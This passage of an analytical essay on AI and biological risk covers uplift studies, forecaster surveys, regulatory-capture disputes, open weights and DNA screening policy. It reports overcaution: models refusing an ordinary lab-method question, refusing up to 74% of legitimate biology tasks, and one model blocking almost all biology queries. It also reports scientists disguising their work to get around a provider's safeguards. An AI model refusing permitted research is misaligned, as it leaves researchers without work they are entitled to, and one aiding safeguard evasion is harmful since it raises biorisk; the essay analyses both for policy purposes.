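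Critics dispute how new the phages are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), by eukaryote, a pseudonymous blogger with an academic background in phages, compares the exercise to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, prompting it with the opening lines and calling the result original verse. An early reviewer on PREreview praised the laboratory work but complained that the study lacked baselines, which made it hard to tell how much the AI had contributed. These are good objections to the claim of invention, but they are less reassuring about safety, since a close variant of a known virus can still be dangerous, and eukaryote wants this line of research to stop. The experiment also depended on skilled scientists, so it is evidence about what AI does for experts.

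### Attempts at misuse

In 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had misused a biological tool to cause real harm. Evidence has since appeared that people try to misuse LLMs in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Kaelber counts five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

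Anthropic says these users were scientists, unlike the untrained loners described in many warnings. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company banned the accounts because users had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but that it was unsure what they intended. Such research can be legitimate and can lead to vaccines. The cases show that some trained researchers want a model's help with dangerous work badly enough to get around the rules. But the cases don't show how much uplift the model gave, and outsiders know of them only through Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and markets its safeguards as a strength.

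### What a long chain does to uplift

Peppin and colleagues stressed that information is only one stage of the biorisk chain and that an attack may stay unlikely even if LLMs improve that stage. This is true, but AI could still make an attack considerably more likely than it was. Suppose an attack has five stages and, to use invented numbers, an attacker's chances of getting through them are 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 50%. If these chances multiply, the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.1%. If AI then raises the third chance from 10% to 20%, the total rises to 0.2%. The other four stages keep the total low, but because they haven't changed, doubling the chance at one stage doubles the total.

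Small gains can also compound. If AI raised each of the five chances by 30%, the overall chance would rise 3.7-fold. A trial that tests one stage at a time, with too few people to detect a 30% gain, could miss the entire increase.

This arithmetic has limits that favor the skeptics. When a stage is already easy, the chance of success can't rise much. At other stages, a novice's chance may be so close to zero that doubling it still leaves it negligible, which is roughly Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of production. But whether a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% matters also depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded.

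In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect laboratory results to the risk of real outbreaks. They surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, asking for the chance that in 2028 humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Given this fivefold uplift in the laboratory, their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

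That is less than simple multiplication would give, but the two are compatible, because states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents can all cause outbreaks without any novice using a chatbot. If 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% came from people whose chances AI multiplied by five, and the other 0.2 points stayed the same, the total would be 0.7%. The forecasters did not give this reasoning, though it also comes close to their answer of 1.3% for a trial in which half the participants succeed.

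The estimates are opinions, and they varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the original risk at 0.005% or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. They had misjudged the trial: their median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group would succeed. Virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off at 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The forecasters expected 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Parry and colleagues collected those answers before the reanalysis showed how many of the failures had begun with wrong advice.

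## Why do critics speak of regulatory capture and oppose oversight of AI models?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI biorisk come from companies that sell AI, and some critics think these companies benefit from the alarm. They argue that the leading developers of closed models publicize a frightening risk, and lawmakers respond with rules that only those developers can afford or satisfy, which puts startups and open-weight rivals at a disadvantage.

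The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made the charge of regulatory capture in September 2023, a few months after Sam Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI. According to Fortune (2023), he said the established companies were "spreading a negative open-source message" because open source was their biggest threat. The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Futurism. He also told fellow scientists who warn about AI that they were helping people "lobbying for a ban on open AI R&D", as quoted by DailyAI. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy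 Based on Fear-Mongering*.

LeCun was answering general fears of AI catastrophe, and Sacks was complaining about state AI laws. None of these attacks was mainly about biorisk. LeCun has since applied the argument to biology. In a speech at the United Nations, *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called dangers such as bad people getting a recipe for a bioweapon "very widely overstated". He compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century. Sacks, who has left his White House post, repeated his charge in August 2026.

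### Does the charge fit the companies' conduct?

OpenAI's explanation for keeping its models closed gives the critics some support. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, predicted that open models would eventually make it easy to cause great harm. But Fortune reports that he also said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic's record less well. California's SB 53, which the company supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. When Sacks repeated the charge, Amodei replied that the company tries to favor proposals that slow down frontier developers and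 help smaller ones.

The exemption addresses the complaint that only rich companies can afford to comply, but not the complaint about open weights, because no open-weight developer, however small, could restrict its model to approved users. SB 53 doesn't require such a restriction, but some proposals for oversight could. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. This leaves open what should happen when the two aims conflict.

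*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so lobbying for a rule that suits one's business is not enough to count. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would secure weak rules or none at all, but most did not think it had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser's own interests, including LeCun's. His employer, Meta, was then releasing open-weight models, and venture capitalists like Gurley invest in startups. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes technology leaders on different sides of the dispute all lobbying for rules that would favor them.

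A rule can help big companies and still be worth having. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how large the danger is and how much the rules would cost, and nobody can learn either from the motives of the people arguing. An interested party can be right, but its interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, and in 2023 the companies offered little.

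### Following the citations

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn tested this complaint on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper advised governments and developers to accept that some models "will be too dangerous to open-source, at least initially". 1a3orn followed every citation about biorisk they could find in it and checked whether each showed that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether each showed that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

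None of the sources passed 1a3orn's test. Anthropic's statements gave conclusions without the data behind them. An overview of the risks called them largely speculative and asked for experiments. The only experiment, an exercise by Soice and colleagues, had no comparison group using only the internet. Several other policy papers also relied on it. A second experiment from the same circle of researchers, which came out while 1a3orn was writing, lacked that comparison too.

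1a3orn's essay also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, which employed two of the first experiment's authors. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Perhaps the funder was sincerely curious, the researchers left out the control group by mistake, and policy papers then overstated their results. Or perhaps the funder paid for "science" that could be cited in support of a ban it already wanted.

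A co-author of the second experiment replied that a comparison with Google would have made the study more rigorous, but that its main point concerned future models, which would act more like cheap expert tutors than reference books. Other commenters noted that the governance paper had not proposed a ban on existing models and stated in a footnote that it was not claiming they were already too risky. As for the money, Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biorisk, as well as the institute whose researcher 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

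These replies make deliberate propaganda less likely, though a funder that supports some dissent can still bias a field through its choice of which questions to fund. The criticism of the citations holds regardless of who funded the work, because a long list of references that leads back to one uncontrolled exercise is weak evidence. RAND and Active Site later ran trials with control groups, so the case for or against biorisk no longer depends on that exercise or on a company's claims.

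### Did the rules come before the evidence?

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the warnings had already lost credibility. Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* recalls predictions in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Within months, the RAND and OpenAI studies found little or no effect. ITIF argues that if lawmakers had acted on the first warnings and banned open-source LLMs, they would have stifled innovation without fixing the underlying weaknesses in biosecurity. It prefers to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply regardless of which technology someone uses.

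ITIF was right that a ban would have rested on very little evidence. But it treated two small studies of early models as conclusive, and a null result for one generation of models can't be relied on once the next arrives. Rodriguez and colleagues showed that even the Active Site trial was soon out of date. If every rule has to wait for a laboratory trial of the latest models, the evidence will always be about models that people no longer use.

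Supporters of oversight also argue that proof of the risk may come only after harm has occurred. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the choice was between developing governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Taken alone, that argument could justify almost any precaution. It is most persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as testing models and reporting the results, and much less persuasive for a ban on releasing weights.

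### Are models the wrong thing to regulate?

*AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay by AI policy writer Dean Ball, makes the practical case against regulating models. Ball argues that legitimate companies will mostly follow the rules, but someone planning a biological attack won't. To keep useful models from that person, the government would have to remove open models, scientific datasets and common software tools from the internet, which would take something like China's Great Firewall. Limiting the rules to the most advanced developers helps only for a while, because smaller and cheaper models soon catch up.

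Ball therefore wants controls on the physical stages of the biorisk chain, where an attacker needs specialized equipment and suppliers. He proposes export controls on machines that make DNA and RNA, mandatory screening of synthesis orders, and identity checks on customers of data centers and of cloud labs, which run experiments by remote command. He thinks these rules would interfere much less with speech and scientific inquiry.

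One reply is that a rule on developers doesn't need the attacker's cooperation. If a company tests a model, finds it dangerous and withholds the weights, the attacker can't download them. The rule fails if another developer, possibly abroad, releases an equally capable model. Sacks makes this point about China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. Kahn answers that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, but those laws are no evidence that it would restrict the release of models for biosecurity reasons.

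Ball's preferred controls have a similar weakness, since an attacker can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also warns that screening against lists of known threats may miss new sequences that AI designs. The main American list had 63 entries, and export controls brought the total for foreign orders to about 150. CSIS concedes that designing a wholly new organism was well beyond the AI of the time. It recommends safeguards on both models and DNA orders because either may fail, whereas Ball treats them as alternatives.

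Another possibility is to control data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the riskiest biological data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. That would let most models stay open. But she says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so those who leave data out of training have to guess.

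### The trouble with thresholds

Even people who accept that some models need oversight have trouble defining which ones. Biden's 2023 order, now revoked, defined them by computing power and by whether they had been trained primarily on biological data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* objects that more computing power doesn't always produce a more capable model, and that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data.

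If "primarily" means more than half, for instance, a model trained on 60 units of biological data and 40 of ordinary text falls under the rule. Adding 30 units of ordinary text lowers the biological share to 46% and exempts the model, even though the amount of biological data is unchanged.

Computing thresholds also go out of date. *AI Biorisk* asks whether regulators should lower the threshold by 10% when a better design cuts the computing a model needs by 10%, even if the improvement works only for some models. As an example of a cheap tool, Ball cites a model for designing genetic sequences, which would have cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers.

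Many advocates of oversight accept these objections. Pannu and colleagues propose testing what a model can do, and padding the training data wouldn't help a developer pass such a test. The objections therefore apply much more strongly to the 2023 order than to their proposal.

### Open weights and marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics of open models should have assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of existing tools, including closed models. They found that most past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, had not measured it. They weigh this unknown risk against benefits that include wider competition, more scientific research, outside scrutiny, and the ability to work on confidential data without sending it to a company.

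They also concede many of the other side's concerns. A developer cannot recall released weights, users can remove the safeguards, and by default the developer doesn't see what anyone does with the model. Biological tools have the same problem. CSIS reports that users could undo a key safeguard on the first version of Evo, a model that designs DNA, and that only a handful of such tools have any safeguards. Anthropic could detect and ban the scientists who disguised their research on pathogens only because they were using a model on its servers. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to do so.

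Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. Suppose ten open models are released, each adding 10% to the risk that existed just before it. Together they multiply the original risk by about 2.6, but a regulator who compares each model only with the one before would approve all ten because each increase looks minor. Comparing each release with the risk at a fixed date avoids this problem, although restricting a new model would be pointless if an equally capable one is already free to download.

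A model's benefits and dangers may also grow together. 1a3orn suggested that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the gain could outweigh a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Commenters replied that the attack to fear is a pandemic, which could kill far more people, and that a model able to help cure cancer could probably help make a weapon too. Others answered that electric light and paper also help weapon-makers, and that the case for limits needs evidence that AI helps attackers more than everyone else. That seems a fair demand, though no trial has yet measured whether it does.

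Ball, ITIF, and Kapoor and colleagues made these arguments in early 2024, when models were much weaker, so their papers are poor evidence of their views on the models of 2026. Ball's point about enforcement holds up better today than his doubt that LLMs could add much to what is on the internet.

### What safeguards cost researchers

Biologists already run into refusals. In September 2026, the scientists Constantinides and Quick gave two Claude models and four open-weight models an ordinary research question about a laboratory method (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the others answered. Quick, who wrote the question and is an expert on the subject, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. The scientists acknowledge that they used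 only one question and one judge.

Results from larger tests are mixed. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate work and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous work, so every system failed to refuse at least 38% of the hazardous tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous subjects. Working biologists are probably refused more often than the public because they ask more such questions.

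Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards impede legitimate biology research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. After an August update, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. The company still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and was working on access for verified scientists.

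These restrictions do not look like a way to win customers, since they push paying biologists toward rivals, including free ones. The company chose them itself, so they are not a result of government oversight, but badly designed oversight could lead to similar restrictions. If a developer were penalized for answering one dangerous question but not for refusing a thousand harmless ones, it would have a strong incentive to refuse too much.

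### What the skeptics would do instead

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to disrupt weapons programs at the points where they have historically struggled. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that export controls deny equipment to a covert program and also force it to buy from scattered sources. The parts may not work together, so the program's scientists have to do more experiments and may never get the system working. She proposes helping countries with weak export controls build better ones.

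She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no verification system. Inspections could help even if inspectors found nothing. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of inspectors or police led programs to stop work for a time, move equipment and possibly destroy stocks, and such disruption harms sensitive organisms.

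She wants bodies such as the National Academies to observe what scientists can and can't do with AI in real experiments. She accepts that regulation might follow but thinks it shouldn't come first. Her measures suit the state programs she studied, but treaty inspections are a poor way to find three people in a rented laboratory, and export controls don't cover equipment bought domestically. Observing scientists would provide better evidence about experts, which is badly lacking, and could be done alongside modest rules.

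Peppin and colleagues want researchers and regulators to assess the whole biorisk chain and to concentrate on biological tools and on LLMs specially trained for relevant biological tasks, instead of all general models. They also oppose requiring tests that lack a sound method. The focus on specialized models made more sense in 2024 than it does now, because Anthropic has since reported significant uplift from a general model. It also requires defining a specialized model, and their definition depends partly on high performance at relevant tasks, which makes their approach similar to the capability tests that Pannu and colleagues propose.

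DNA synthesis screening has support on both sides, from Ball as well as from Altman and Amodei. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy under the same executive order that led to the July rules on laboratory research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked, and report suspicious requests. The machines must refuse any job that approved software hasn't cleared. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

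The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would also bind competitors that now save money by skipping safeguards. Critics call the same pattern regulatory capture in AI, yet few of them object to it here. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one bill that covers every supplier and pass it early in the next Congress.
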